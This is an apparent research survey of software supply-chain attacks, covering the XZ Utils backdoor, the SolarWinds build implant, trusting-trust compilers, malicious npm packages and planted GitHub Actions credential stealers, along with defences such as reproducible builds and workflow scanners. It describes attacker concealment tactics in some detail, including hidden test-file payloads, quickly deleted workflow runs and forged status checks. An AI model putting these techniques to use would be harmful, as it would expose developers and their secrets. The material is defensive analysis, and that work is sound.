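Some analysts believe the request was meant to hide the backdoor. Bachmeyer (2024), writing on oss-security, suspects that the attackers used ifunc as a covert flag because its technical problems gave them an excuse to switch it off in the fuzz builds, and the malicious script stopped wherever it was off. Leininger (2024), who was leading a search for similar backdoors in other packages, replied approvingly, "Uncynically, I like this conspiracy theory." However, Bachmeyer was inferring the motive without direct evidence.

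The request can also be read as routine maintenance. Cox writes that it "may well be innocuous on its own", though it also prepared for using ifunc later. Lins and colleagues accept that ifunc and OSS-Fuzz were incompatible, and the request's title refers to a numbered issue that it was meant to fix. Gentoo users, whose sshd was not vulnerable to the backdoor, also began to see crashes in version 5.6.0, which Cox attributes to an actual ifunc bug.

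Fedora's *xz-5.6.0-3.fc41* (2024) records that on 4 March 2024 the distribution's packager, Richard Jones, also disabled ifunc, to work around a reported bug. The malicious script stopped when ifunc was missing, so he must have removed the backdoor from that package without knowing it existed.

The build files weaken Bachmeyer's version of the theory, because the fuzz builds would have excluded the backdoor anyway. A more modest version is still plausible. With ifunc on, the fuzzers might have kept reporting crashes in the code that the attack needed, and somebody might have decided to remove ifunc. Jia Tan's later conduct makes a hidden motive easy to believe, but the request alone was weak evidence of an attack, because an honest maintainer facing the same incompatibility would probably have made it too. A reviewer in 2023 could reasonably have asked for a narrower change, such as disabling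 ifunc only in the builds that used the incompatible sanitizer.

### A stray character that disabled a sandbox

Jia Tan also weakened a protection without adding code to the program. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files it does not need, which limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over the program. The `xz` command can use it as a sandbox.

Not every system supports Landlock, so the build checks for it. CMake, one of the two build systems that XZ supports, does this by compiling a small test program that refers to Landlock's functions. If the program compiles, CMake includes the sandbox; otherwise, it treats Landlock as unsupported and builds `xz` without the sandbox.

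In late February 2024, Jia Tan replaced a simpler check with one of this kind. The stated reason was sensible, since some systems have Landlock's header file but lack the functions. But the new test program had a single dot at the start of an otherwise empty line, which made it invalid C. Compilation therefore failed on every system, and CMake never enabled the sandbox (Collin, quoted in Velvindron, 2024). Collin fixed the check on 30 March, the day after the backdoor became public.

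The dot probably had little practical effect. In another message to oss-security, sjw (2024) reports that it was only in version 5.6.1, that it affected only CMake builds, and that no distribution was known to use CMake for XZ. Its purpose is unclear. Cox points out that the sandbox belongs to the `xz` command and not to liblzma, so disabling it did not help the attack on sshd.

The change is troubling for anyone designing checks, though. A search for malicious code in the finished program would find none, because the only difference is that some protective code is missing. Fuzzing would not reveal the change, because the decompressor still works. The build would not report an error unless the person running it had explicitly required the sandbox, because a failed feature check is normal on older systems. One way to notice the change would be to build the old and new versions on a machine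 known to support Landlock and compare the lists of enabled features.

Even then, someone would have to judge why the feature was missing, because it can be disabled for ordinary reasons. In *Consider building with --disable-sandbox* (October 2025), Raiskup asked Fedora to consider disabling the same sandbox because it made some package builds fail on machines without Landlock. Raiskup was open about what the change would remove, whereas Jia Tan claimed in the commit to be making detection more accurate.

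### How Andres Freund found the backdoor

Freund is a database developer at Microsoft and, by his own account, not a security researcher. In March 2024 he noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. Failed logins took about 0.8 seconds, up from about 0.3. He had also seen Valgrind errors involving liblzma.

The delay was a side effect of the backdoor's search for the function it was built to replace. Each time sshd started a new process for a login, the backdoor searched through tables of function names, which was slow. Freund recorded the processor's path through sshd with the backdoor active and inactive, then looked for where the recordings diverged, which led him to liblzma. He first assumed that someone had compromised Debian's package, then found the altered macro in the project's own release archive. He alerted the distributions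 on 28 March and the public the next day, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

By then the backdoor was in the development versions of Debian and Fedora and in the beta of Fedora 40, but it had not reached the stable releases that most servers run. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. They reasonably call the discovery lucky, since a better-written backdoor could have done the same harm without the half-second delay.

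The Valgrind errors were an earlier and more systematic warning. According to Cox's timeline, they began to appear in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, in the function through which liblzma called the backdoor. The reports went to the project, where Jia Tan was handling such problems. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". The real fix came the next day, in new versions of the two malicious test files. Jia Tan said that the original files had come from a random generator on a local machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed so that others could reproduce them.

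That explanation offered a chance to catch the attack. If the files really came from a generator with a fixed seed, Jia Tan could have supplied the generator, and anyone could have run it and compared the results. Nobody appears to have asked for it. Lins and colleagues recommend that repositories store the commands that create test files, and run them during test setup, instead of storing binary files. A project can't do this for every test file, since some are real damaged files that users sent in, but it could require the commands whenever a contributor says a tool produced the file.

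Of the routine checks, only a memory checker run on the shipped library reported a problem. Fuzzers use the same general type of oracle. The checker needed no secret key or unusual input, because the faulty code ran whenever a program loaded the library. The follow-up failed because the distributions' maintainers reasonably left the diagnosis to the project, and therefore to the person who had planted the backdoor. Someone who had no part in the original change could have asked why fixing a memory error required new test data.

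Debian's build servers had run the malicious scripts while packaging XZ, with whatever access those servers had. Removing the backdoor from users' machines therefore did not rule out tampering on the servers. On 30 March Debian stopped its builds and began reinstalling the servers, although nobody had found evidence that the scripts did anything there except alter liblzma.

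## Generated files and release archives that differ from the reviewed source

The altered macro in the XZ Utils attack was in the release archive but not in the repository, so someone who read every commit would not have seen it. Shipped software can differ from the reviewed source in three ways: somebody adds files while packing the release, an intruder tampers with the machine that builds it, or the compiler inserts code. The main defense is to rebuild the software from the reviewed source on another machine and compare the results.

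### Files that exist only in the release

Most differences between a release and its repository are benign. Packaging tools fill in version numbers, compress code and add generated files. *SoK: Towards Reproducibility for Software Packages in Scripting Language Ecosystems* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 93,252 package files from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which found that 65% differed from the linked repository.

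Attackers can add malicious code to a release without changing the reviewed source. Attackers compromised the automated build of ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The source on GitHub was clean, but the version on PyPI contained a cryptocurrency miner.

Some of the missing files are source code. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) examined 28 popular Java packages that Google or Oracle had rebuilt independently. In each package, the source files differed between the developers' build and the rebuild in more than comments and formatting. In 23 of the 28, at least one Java file was missing from the commit. Build plugins had generated nearly all of these files, for example to record the version number or to parse a small language. The study selected only packages with discrepancies, so its results don't show how often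 Java packages in general have missing files.

A reviewer who reads the commit can't review a file that is generated later, during the build. They can review the settings of the plugin that generates it, but a compromised plugin could still write malicious code into the file. Generating the file again and comparing the two copies doesn't always work, because the output can differ between builds. When Dietrich and Hassanshahi built one library ten times, its parser generator wrote the same checks in varying order.

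### A compromised build machine: SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intruders inserted a backdoor during the build, without needing to change the repository. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes their implant on the company's build server, which checked every second for Microsoft's build tool. When the tool began to compile SolarWinds' network-management product, the implant replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original after the build finished.

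SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said the attack did not involve the company's source-control systems or change any source code there, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Experimenting With New Software Build System*. The attack affected three versions of the product, released between March and June 2020. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), his statement to a US Senate committee, he conceded that code signing had proved inadequate. The company planned to build its software in several independent pipelines and check that compiled releases matched the source. That is a sensible response to this attack, since an uninfected second machine would have compiled the original file and produced a different program from the infected one.

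### A compromised compiler, and diverse double-compiling

Rebuilding a program on a second machine won't expose malicious code if both machines use the same corrupted compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to make such a compiler. Thompson's first change made the compiler recognize the source code of the Unix login program and compile in an extra password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. His second change made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, and the installed compiler would still put them back whenever someone used it to compile the compiler again.

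Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. That is too pessimistic if a second compiler is available. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses one. Suppose that *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its supposed source code, and *T* is an unrelated compiler that the tester trusts. Write $c(s, X)$ for the program that results from compiling $s$ with compiler $X$. The tester makes two programs in turn:

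$$B = c(s, T), \qquad C = c(s, B)$$

*B* will not be identical to *A*, because *T* has its own way of translating source into machine instructions. But *B* should behave as *s* specifies, so when it compiles *s* it should produce exactly the bytes that an honest *A* would contain. If *A* hides Thompson's changes, *C* will lack them and the comparison will fail. (This assumes that *A* was compiled with its own version; otherwise the first step uses the source of the older compiler that built it.)

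Wheeler (2010) points out in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the trusted compiler can be slow, or even malicious, as long as the malice doesn't affect this particular result. The dissertation proves formally that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, the large compiler that many Linux distributions use, and a small Lisp compiler containing a deliberate attack. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source, because a backdoor written openly in it would pass the test.

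### Rebuilding a release, step by step

A build is reproducible if the same instructions, applied to the same source in the same environment, produce the same files, bit for bit. Testers cannot check every circumstance, so they vary things that should not affect the output, such as the system clock and the name of the build folder.

A reproducible build makes it possible to check a release, but somebody outside the project also has to find out what went into it. The check has three steps:

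1. **Identify the source commit.** The checker looks for the repository's address and the commit in the package's own files, the registry's records or the repository's release tags. Tags can move, so a full commit hash is safer.
2. **Rebuild independently.** The checker recreates the original tools and dependencies, in the right versions, on a machine that the original builder does not control.
3. **Compare.** If the two files are identical, the check is complete. If they differ, somebody or some tool has to decide whether the difference matters.

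Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, call a package verifiable if an outsider who starts with only the published file can complete this process. They distinguish four levels of match:

| Level | What has to match | Example of a difference it allows |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Every byte | None |
| L2 | The contents of every file | Dates stored in the archive |
| L3 | Everything except known non-executable content | Documentation or generated package details |
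| L4 | Behavior | Different instructions with the same effect |

They count L1 to L3 as verified. They did not test for L4, because no tool can reliably decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same way.

### What a provenance attestation adds

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how somebody produced a file. For a Python package it typically names the source repository, the commit and the CI workflow, so it can supply the answer to step 1. But it is a record of the original build and not a second build:

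| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature on a release | The holder of the signing key approved this exact file | Whether the file matches any source |
| Valid provenance attestation | The signer links this exact file to a certain commit and workflow | Whether the build machine was clean and the record complete |
| Identical independent rebuild | This source can produce this exact file | Whether the source and the shared build tools are honest |

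If SolarWinds had published attestations from its infected server, those attestations could have listed the correct commit and build process even though the product contained the backdoor.

Attestations can also record the wrong commit without anyone lying. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun. One commit triggered the release workflow, and a later commit changed the version number to 1.5.2. The attestation recorded the first commit, so a tool that rebuilt the package from that commit produced version 1.5.1.

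Solarin and colleagues found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Packages that had them were much easier to verify, but mostly because of how the projects that adopt attestations build their software. When the researchers checked the same packages with and without the recorded information, using it raised the share verified by at most 3.6 percentage points, and for Ruby packages the share fell by 0.9 points.

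### How often independent rebuilds match

Solarin and colleagues tried to verify the latest release of 34,005 packages from four registries as of May 2026. Their tool was fully automatic and used only information available through the registries. These are the results for packages without attestations:

| Registry | Rebuilt and compared | Verified, among those compared |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% |
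| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% |

Rust packages had the highest verification rate, partly because they normally include a file that records the source commit. The rates leave out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. The rates may therefore overstate how much of a registry an outsider can verify, but a better tool might verify more of the included packages.

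Finding the right commit and recreating the original build conditions was a bigger problem than random variation in the builds. When the tool built a package twice, the two results were identical in at least 93% of cases in every registry. The researchers examined 134 packages that did not match byte for byte and identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. In 38 cases a CI workflow had modified source files, and in 28 it had generated files that the rebuild lacked.

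Those last two groups are hard for a defender to distinguish from an attack on the release process, which would also modify or add files after review. The tool deliberately used each registry's standard build commands instead of rerunning the project's own workflow, which might contain a malicious step. This exposes added files, but it also flags legitimate projects whose workflows add files. When the researchers reran the workflows for 210 packages, the result improved for only five.

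Dietrich, White and colleagues tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, all without compiled components, using two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. Macaron built 68.0% of them and oss-rebuild 56.5%. Both tools succeeded on 5,066 releases, and for 96.3% of these they selected the same repository and commit.

That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the tools chose the right commit, because both rely on similar clues. The researchers therefore compared the Python files in the chosen commit with those in the published package, ignoring comments and formatting. They could confirm a match for 83.9% of macaron's rebuilds and 93.8% of oss-rebuild's. But only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt packages, respectively, were identical to the published ones.

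Linux distributions do much better. Debian's testing version, which will become its next stable release, had a reproducibility rate of over 98% on every processor type in May 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The previous version had passed 95% on the most common processor type in 2025, as van Baal-Ilić reported for the project. Debian compiles packages on its own servers and records the build environment in a file, so a rebuilder does not have to guess it. PyPI and npm, by contrast, accept finished packages that maintainers have built in their own ways.

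Research cited by Dietrich, White and colleagues found that Nix, another system that controls its own builds, also has a high but imperfect rate of reproducible builds. IzzyOnDroid, a repository of Android apps, is in between, with reproducible builds for 66.7% of its apps in June 2026, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice. Java is far behind. *AROMA+* (Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) found automatic rebuilding feasible for 32% of packages on the main Java registry, and 12% of those matched completely. The sample ended in May 2023 and deliberately included old packages, so newer releases may do better.

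### Harmless differences and false alarms

If rebuilds of honest packages often differ, a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that one release in 10,000 has been tampered with during the build, and that every tampered release produces a mismatch. The measured rates then imply roughly the following, if all the mismatches in the studies were harmless:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Honest releases flagged | False alarms for each real attack |
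|---|---|---|
| Any byte differs (Python, oss-rebuild) | 81% | About 8,100 |
| A difference remains after harmless ones are removed (same tool) | 21% | About 2,100 |
| Any byte differs (Debian testing) | Under 2% | Under 200 |

The second row uses daleq4py, a tool that Dietrich, White and colleagues wrote to recognize harmless differences. It converts each package into a list of facts, applies rules that remove irrelevant ones and compares the rest. One rule removes the name and version of the packaging tool if that tool is on a trusted list. Because daleq4py calculates file hashes itself, another rule ignores the package's internal list of them, which changes whenever any other file does. With these rules, 78.9% of the oss-rebuild packages whose source had already matched counted as equivalent to the published ones.

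Each rule also creates a risk, because if it removes something that can affect the program, an attacker could hide a change there. The researchers reviewed their rules by hand to prevent this, but have not verified them by machine. Similarly, Solarin and colleagues treat their L3 matches as evidence that a package corresponds to its source, not as proof that every ignored difference is safe.

It is better to remove the differences where they arise. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which none of the Ruby packages tested was reproducible at first. After the researchers fixed the timestamp, 97.1% were. For Python, a small patch to the packaging tool raised the share of reproducible packages from 12.2% to 98%. The experiment tested only the standard packaging commands, so projects with complex workflows would gain less.

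A mismatch also deserves more attention in a package that had matched for years than in one that has never been reproducible, where another failure reveals little. Debian now acts on this distinction. In May, Debian (2026) announced that its software would keep new packages out of testing if they could not be reproduced, and would block updates that made an existing package unreproducible, though the release team expects to allow some exceptions. An honest maintainer who updates a build tool may also trigger the rule, but at a failure rate under 2%, people have time to investigate.

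### Which source to rebuild from

A rebuild can only reveal differences from its starting point. The following table assumes that the rebuild machine is clean and that builds are otherwise reproducible:

| Where the malicious logic is | Rebuild from git | Rebuild from the release archive |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the release archive | Differs from the shipped program | Matches |
| Only on the original build machine | Differs | Differs |
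| In the git repository | Matches | Matches |
| In a compiler that both builds use | Matches | Matches |

XZ belongs in the first row because the macro that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive. Debian built its package from that archive, so rebuilding from it under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor, and even a perfect reproducibility score would have given no protection. A build from git would have produced a library without the backdoor, which would not have matched Debian's.

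Investigators might still have misunderstood the failure. The altered macro carried a higher version number, so they could easily have blamed the mismatch on a newer version of GNU's tools, the kind of cause that Solarin and colleagues found most often in honest packages. To rule that out, they would have had to compare the macro with GNU's published copy.

A popular proposal after the attack was to discard the generated files in release archives and regenerate them. Bunk (2024), in *New supply-chain security tool*, a message to a mailing list on reproducible builds, points out that Debian had already regenerated the configure script when it built the infected packages. The macro was one of the files from which the script is generated, so the new script contained the malicious lines too. Regeneration only removes malicious changes made to the generated files themselves.

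Bunk was replying to a developer known as kpcyrd, who wanted distributions to stop accepting such preprocessed archives as source, so that future attackers would have to commit their backdoors to git, where everybody could see them. Bunk attached the altered macro and asked whether readers could find the malicious part without help, and whether they would have noticed it without knowing that something was hidden. The objection is fair, because reviewers can miss malicious code in git too. But kpcyrd's rule would still have helped by putting the macro in front of the project's other developers, with a date and an author, and leaving a permanent record for later investigators.

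Lucas Nussbaum's debaudit service has since added a check on this earlier step. It examines whether Debian's source packages are faithful to the original source, according to a Reproducible Builds report reposted on longform.social. Together with the existing rebuilds, it could cover the path from the original source to the installed program.

Neither check would have flagged the stray dot that disabled the XZ sandbox. Jia Tan committed it to git, so every rebuild from the repository with the same build system would also have left out the sandbox. The same applies to any backdoor in a committed build script.

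A script that only steals credentials can also steal the rebuilder's, because rebuilding runs the script again. Rebuild machines should therefore hold no valuable credentials.

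## Dependency manifests, CI workflows and editor settings that run code

Some supporting files look like plain settings but can start a program before anyone runs the project's own software.

| File | What runs | When | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency manifest | Install scripts in the fetched packages, and later the packages' ordinary code | During installation, or when a build or program loads the package | That of the account doing the installing |
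| CI workflow | The listed commands, and any reusable actions the workflow names | After a push, a proposed change or another event | The runner, the repository's token and any secrets the workflow requests |
| Editor or coding-assistant setting | A task | When a developer opens the folder and trusts it | That of the developer's own account |

### Packages that a manifest brings in

A package manager fetches each package listed in a manifest and everything that package depends on, so one new line can add dozens of packages written by different people.

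The event-stream attack of 2018 used a package's ordinary code. The maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, no longer used it and handed it to a volunteer. In September the volunteer added a dependency on a small package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. A malicious version, 0.1.1, appeared on 5 October. Because event-stream accepted any compatible version, new installations picked it up automatically. The attack then took three steps:

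1. When a program loaded flatmap-stream, a few extra lines read an encrypted text that the package stored as test data.
2. The lines tried to decrypt the text, using the description of the project being built as the key. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, produced working code. Other projects carried on as normal.
3. During Copay's release build, the decrypted code altered a file in another package. The finished wallet then contained code that stole the keys of large accounts.

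As in the XZ attack, the payload was in test data and needed a second file to activate it. The extra lines were in the published package but missing from its source on GitHub. Developers found them in November while investigating a warning about an outdated encryption function. The secret key was easy to guess, and investigators recovered it by trying the descriptions of public packages.

A 2026 attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, relied on an install script. On 31 March an attacker used a maintainer's hijacked account to publish two malicious versions. Axios's own code contained nothing harmful, but its manifest listed a new dependency, plain-crypto-js. That package's install script downloaded a remote-control program and then removed traces of itself. The two versions were available for about three hours. Axios never loaded plain-crypto-js, so a tool that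 looks for unused dependencies could have flagged it. Legitimate projects also have unused dependencies, however, so such a flag would not by itself indicate an attack.

### Install scripts and lockfiles

Package managers for JavaScript have become much stricter about install scripts, while some for other languages still run a package's code by default:

| Package manager | What a fetched package can run during installation |
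|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript), since version 12 | Only scripts that the project has allowed |
| pnpm (JavaScript), since version 10 | Only scripts that the project has allowed |
| Bun (JavaScript) | Only scripts of packages on a trusted list |
| pip (Python) | Nothing for a ready-built package, but build code for a source package |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | A configuration script, if the package contains code to compile |
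| Cargo (Rust) | Nothing when it fetches the package, but a build script when it compiles it |
| Go | Nothing |

The stricter rules would have stopped the axios script in any project that had not approved it, but not event-stream, whose malicious code ran when a program loaded the package rather than from an install script. Blocking install scripts therefore protects people who only install a package much more than those who also use it.

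A lockfile keeps the same manifest from fetching different code on different days. It covers indirect dependencies as well as the packages the manifest names. A project that had locked flatmap-stream 0.1.0 in September 2018 would have kept that harmless version after 5 October, until somebody updated the lockfile. The hash in the lockfile also shows whether a package's contents have changed since the project recorded it.

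A lockfile doesn't protect a project if a developer creates or updates it while a malicious version is current, because it then pins that version. `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the manifest doesn't match, whereas `npm install` can update the lockfile to fit a changed manifest. An ordinary npm lockfile also doesn't protect the users of a library, because npm leaves it out of the published package. A lockfile covers only packages, so it doesn't control what else an install script downloads.

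An attacker can also edit the lockfile, replacing a package's address and hash with those of a malicious copy. A reviewer may miss the change, since lockfiles run to thousands of lines and GitHub hides their changes by default. A program can check the lockfile more reliably by confirming that each address belongs to the expected registry and each hash matches the registry's record.

### Actions that change beneath a workflow

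Many workflow steps use an action, a reusable component that usually comes from another repository. The line `uses: actions/checkout@v4`, for example, runs an action that copies the project's files onto the runner. Here, `v4` is a tag, which the action's owner can move to a different commit. A workflow can instead pin the action by naming the full commit hash, which always refers to the same code.

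In March 2025 an attacker moved the tags of the popular GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files to a malicious commit. Every workflow that referred to the action by tag ran the new code the next time it started. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack leaked secrets across thousands of repositories. Nobody had edited the workflows in those repositories, so there was no proposed change to which a suspicion score could be assigned.

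One compromised action can also lead to others. Attackers compromised the vulnerability scanner Trivy on 19 March 2026. The security company Sysdig then found the same credential stealer in two workflows maintained by another security firm, Checkmarx. Sysdig took this as a sign that the attackers had used credentials stolen through Trivy, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Planted workflows in autumn 2026

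An attacker who has a developer's GitHub token may be able to add a malicious workflow to every repository where the developer can make changes, without having to compromise an action.

GhostAction, a campaign that plants credential-stealing workflows in GitHub repositories, was first reported in September 2025. At first it reached 817 repositories belonging to 327 users and took 3,325 secrets, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The campaign returned in late August 2026 and grew quickly in October. The attackers used the account of Henry Wu, the original author of an Uber project, to push a malicious workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. By 9 October the security firm Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had committed the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories. A later count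 in The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) puts the number of secrets the attackers tried to extract at 3,174.

The workflow was disguised as a security audit. It ran after any push, read the secrets that the repository's other workflows used, and searched the current files and the entire Git history for 13 types of credential, including keys committed by mistake and later deleted. It sent all of this to the attacker's server. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, reports that the attacker added the workflow even to repositories untouched for a decade. Socket confirmed that it had run in some repositories, but the published reports don't include the number. Socket had not yet seen malicious releases on the Python or Rust registries.

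Another campaign, Gheist, had begun by 15 September. Its workflow printed a repository's secrets to the run's log. The attacker's tool then downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the run seconds later. *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (IntelFusions, 2026) points out that defenders had no outside address to block, because the secrets left through GitHub itself. McCarthy and Ramati (*Gheist*, 2026) recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 accounts. The attack succeeded in some private repositories, but GitHub's new practice of holding suspicious runs for approval had been stopping it in public ones.

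The best-measured campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November. Its attacker held stolen credentials for 4,837 accounts and worked in four stages:

1. **Test.** The attacker opened a harmless-looking proposal to find out whether the account could write to the repository.
2. **Plant.** If it could, the attacker sometimes pushed a script of about 1,500 lines. The script usually went into an existing workflow. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* also found copies in ordinary shell scripts that CI already ran.
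3. **Steal.** The script collected the workflow's secrets, the runner's memory and cloud credentials. It also looked for tokens for AI tools.
4. **Clean up.** The attacker reverted the change and deleted the run with its logs, usually within a minute.

News reports sometimes merged the first two stages. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, writes that the payload reached tens of thousands of repositories, but StepSecurity explains that most received only the test and that the stealer went to thousands. The counts for the separate campaigns are as follows:

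| Campaign | Tested or targeted | Malicious file planted | Stealer known to have run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, October | Over 30,000 repositories | Tens of thousands of repositories | In some, with no published total |
| Gheist, September and October | No published total | Over 13,500 branches | In some private repositories |
| wfx-loot, November | 61,764 repositories | At least 8,093 repositories | At least 1,806 repositories |

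The wfx-loot figures come from The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). Bailey's *wfx-loot* (2026) reports that Aikido, the security firm that named the campaign, later raised the last figure to 1,835. Even so, the stealer is known to have run in only about 3% of the repositories the attacker tested. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only public repositories. The planted figure comes from another firm, SafeDep, which searched only default branches, so dividing one figure by the other gives at best a rough success rate.

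In 771 of the 8,093 repositories, the attacker put the stealer in an install hook in the project's own manifest, so it would also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's dependencies. npm's new restrictions apply to scripts in fetched packages, so they do little against a hook in the project itself.

The quick clean-up hides the malicious change from any later scan that checks only the current state of a branch. If the change is there for one minute, a daily scan has about a 1 in 1,440 chance of catching it. A scanner that checks each push would examine every change, but it would often finish after the stealer had run. Afterwards, the clearest sign may be a missing run number in the workflow history.

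Zorz reports that the script could change settings in Amazon and Azure cloud accounts so that the attacker kept access even after the owner replaced every token. It could also forge passing status checks, which some projects require before they accept a change. Automated publishing carried the payload into one PHP package and two releases of a Go package. In the Go releases, the payload was only in a workflow file, which Go builds never run.

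Aikido thinks different people ran GhostAction and wfx-loot. But wfx-loot struck GhostAction's victims at a significantly higher rate than other accounts, and its attacker hid the stealer inside GhostAction's own workflow in over 100 repositories.

Attackers can use a planted workflow for more than theft. Robert, a blogger, describes a July 2026 attack in which the affected packages' code was clean and installing them ran nothing. The attackers had altered the workflow files so that the repositories' runners searched the internet for vulnerable web servers.

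### What workflow scanners look for

Several free tools search workflow files for security weaknesses. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared nine of them on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. They sorted the tools' 83 rules into ten types of weakness. The table shows which tools look for each type and how many cases they reported:

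| Weakness | Cases reported by each scanner that looks for it |
|---|---|
| Uses files without checking that they are intact | poutine 125, zizmor 3,620 |
| Has a condition that is always true | actionlint 79, poutine 6, zizmor 0 |
| Grants more permissions than it needs | actionlint 24, poutine 47, scorecard 2,349, zizmor 2,296 |
| Uses features that GitHub no longer supports properly | actionlint 2,094, zizmor 0 |
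| Runs no security checks | scorecard 2,638, zizmor 8 |
| May run text from outsiders as a command | actionlint 31, poutine 107, scorecard 5, semgrep 255, zizmor 1,778 |
| Uses a component with a known flaw | poutine 121, zizmor 0 |
| Lets outsiders trigger a run with extra privileges | poutine 201, scorecard 16, semgrep 15, zizmor 196 |
| Handles secrets unsafely | actionlint 0, ggshield 5, poutine 0, zizmor 89 |
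| Uses actions that are not pinned | frizbee 8,020, pinny 9,811, scharf 10,202, scorecard 11,347, zizmor 2,003 |

The scanners' results often differ, mainly because they define the weaknesses differently. For example, poutine reports excessive permissions only in certain high-risk situations, while scorecard reports any workflow that doesn't declare its permissions at the top. Even when totals are similar, the scanners may be counting different things. Poutine and zizmor report almost the same number of privileged triggers, but poutine reports one only when there is a dangerous combination of steps, while zizmor needs only the trigger itself.

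To check the tools' reports, the researchers examined 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses. On the seven types of weakness that poutine and zizmor both cover, poutine found only 11% of the weaknesses, and 57% of its reports were correct. Zizmor found 59%, but only 23% of its reports were correct. Tools that specialize in unpinned actions did much better. Scharf, for instance, found 90% of unpinned actions with almost no false reports.

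Fares and colleagues suggest combining scanners, which is practical because seven of the nine typically take less than half a second per workflow. But current scanners mostly examine the actions that a workflow names directly. If one of those actions uses another that a third party later compromises, even combined scanners may miss the compromise.

### Fixes that never reach older branches

Even when a maintainer fixes a weakness in a workflow, the old version often remains on other branches. Many projects keep separate release branches for versions that people still use, and each branch has its own copy of the workflow files.

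Ma and colleagues used zizmor to scan 1.9 million commits that changed workflows and identified 69,865 security fixes on projects' default branches. Of the 474,490 release branches they then examined, 47.3% still had the weakness and 36.1% didn't contain the workflow at all. Among branches that did contain it, 74.0% were still vulnerable. That share was much the same among branches with recent commits, so abandoned branches don't explain the result. When maintainers deliberately carried a fix over to a release branch, the median delay was 243 days.

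Unpinned actions were among the weaknesses most often left unfixed, remaining on 91.6% of the relevant branches. A project that pinned its actions after the tj-actions attack may therefore still run the unpinned versions when it builds an older release. When a release branch changes, an escalation system should check the workflow on that branch, because a clean result from the default branch may not apply.

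These figures depend on zizmor's accuracy, and the two studies disagree about that. Ma and colleagues checked 200 files by hand and judged 96.8% of its reports correct, while Fares and colleagues found 23% correct. The studies used different versions and samples. They may also have defined a correct report differently, since a report can be correct under zizmor's own rule and still describe something that another researcher would not call a weakness. If the stricter judgment is closer to the truth, some of the missing fixes matter little.

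### Why a scanner can pass a malicious workflow

Workflow scanners mostly look for mistakes that would let an outsider take control, but someone who plants a malicious workflow already has it. StepSecurity stresses that the wfx-loot attacker exploited no bug in GitHub and used valid tokens as a developer would.

The scanners' rules would not flag the GhostAction workflow. An authorized push started it, so it didn't need a trigger that gives outsiders extra privileges. Its author had written the commands, so it didn't have to run text supplied by a stranger. A tool that searches for passwords written into the file would also miss the theft, because a workflow refers to stored secrets by name.

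What remains is a step that reads a secret and sends it over the network. Honest workflows do this whenever they publish a package or deploy a website:

| | Honest deployment | Planted stealer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The key for the hosting service | Every secret it can find |
| Sends it to | The hosting service | The attacker's server |
| Exploits a weakness | No | No |

Without information on which secrets the project needs to send, and where, a scanner can't reliably tell a malicious workflow from a legitimate one. It might still flag a malicious workflow for a careless detail, such as an unpinned action. But this would be weak evidence of malice, because 50 of the 54 workflows that Fares and colleagues examined by hand contained at least one weakness. Even if every malicious workflow had one too, finding a weakness would raise the odds of malice by a factor of only 54/50, or 1.08.

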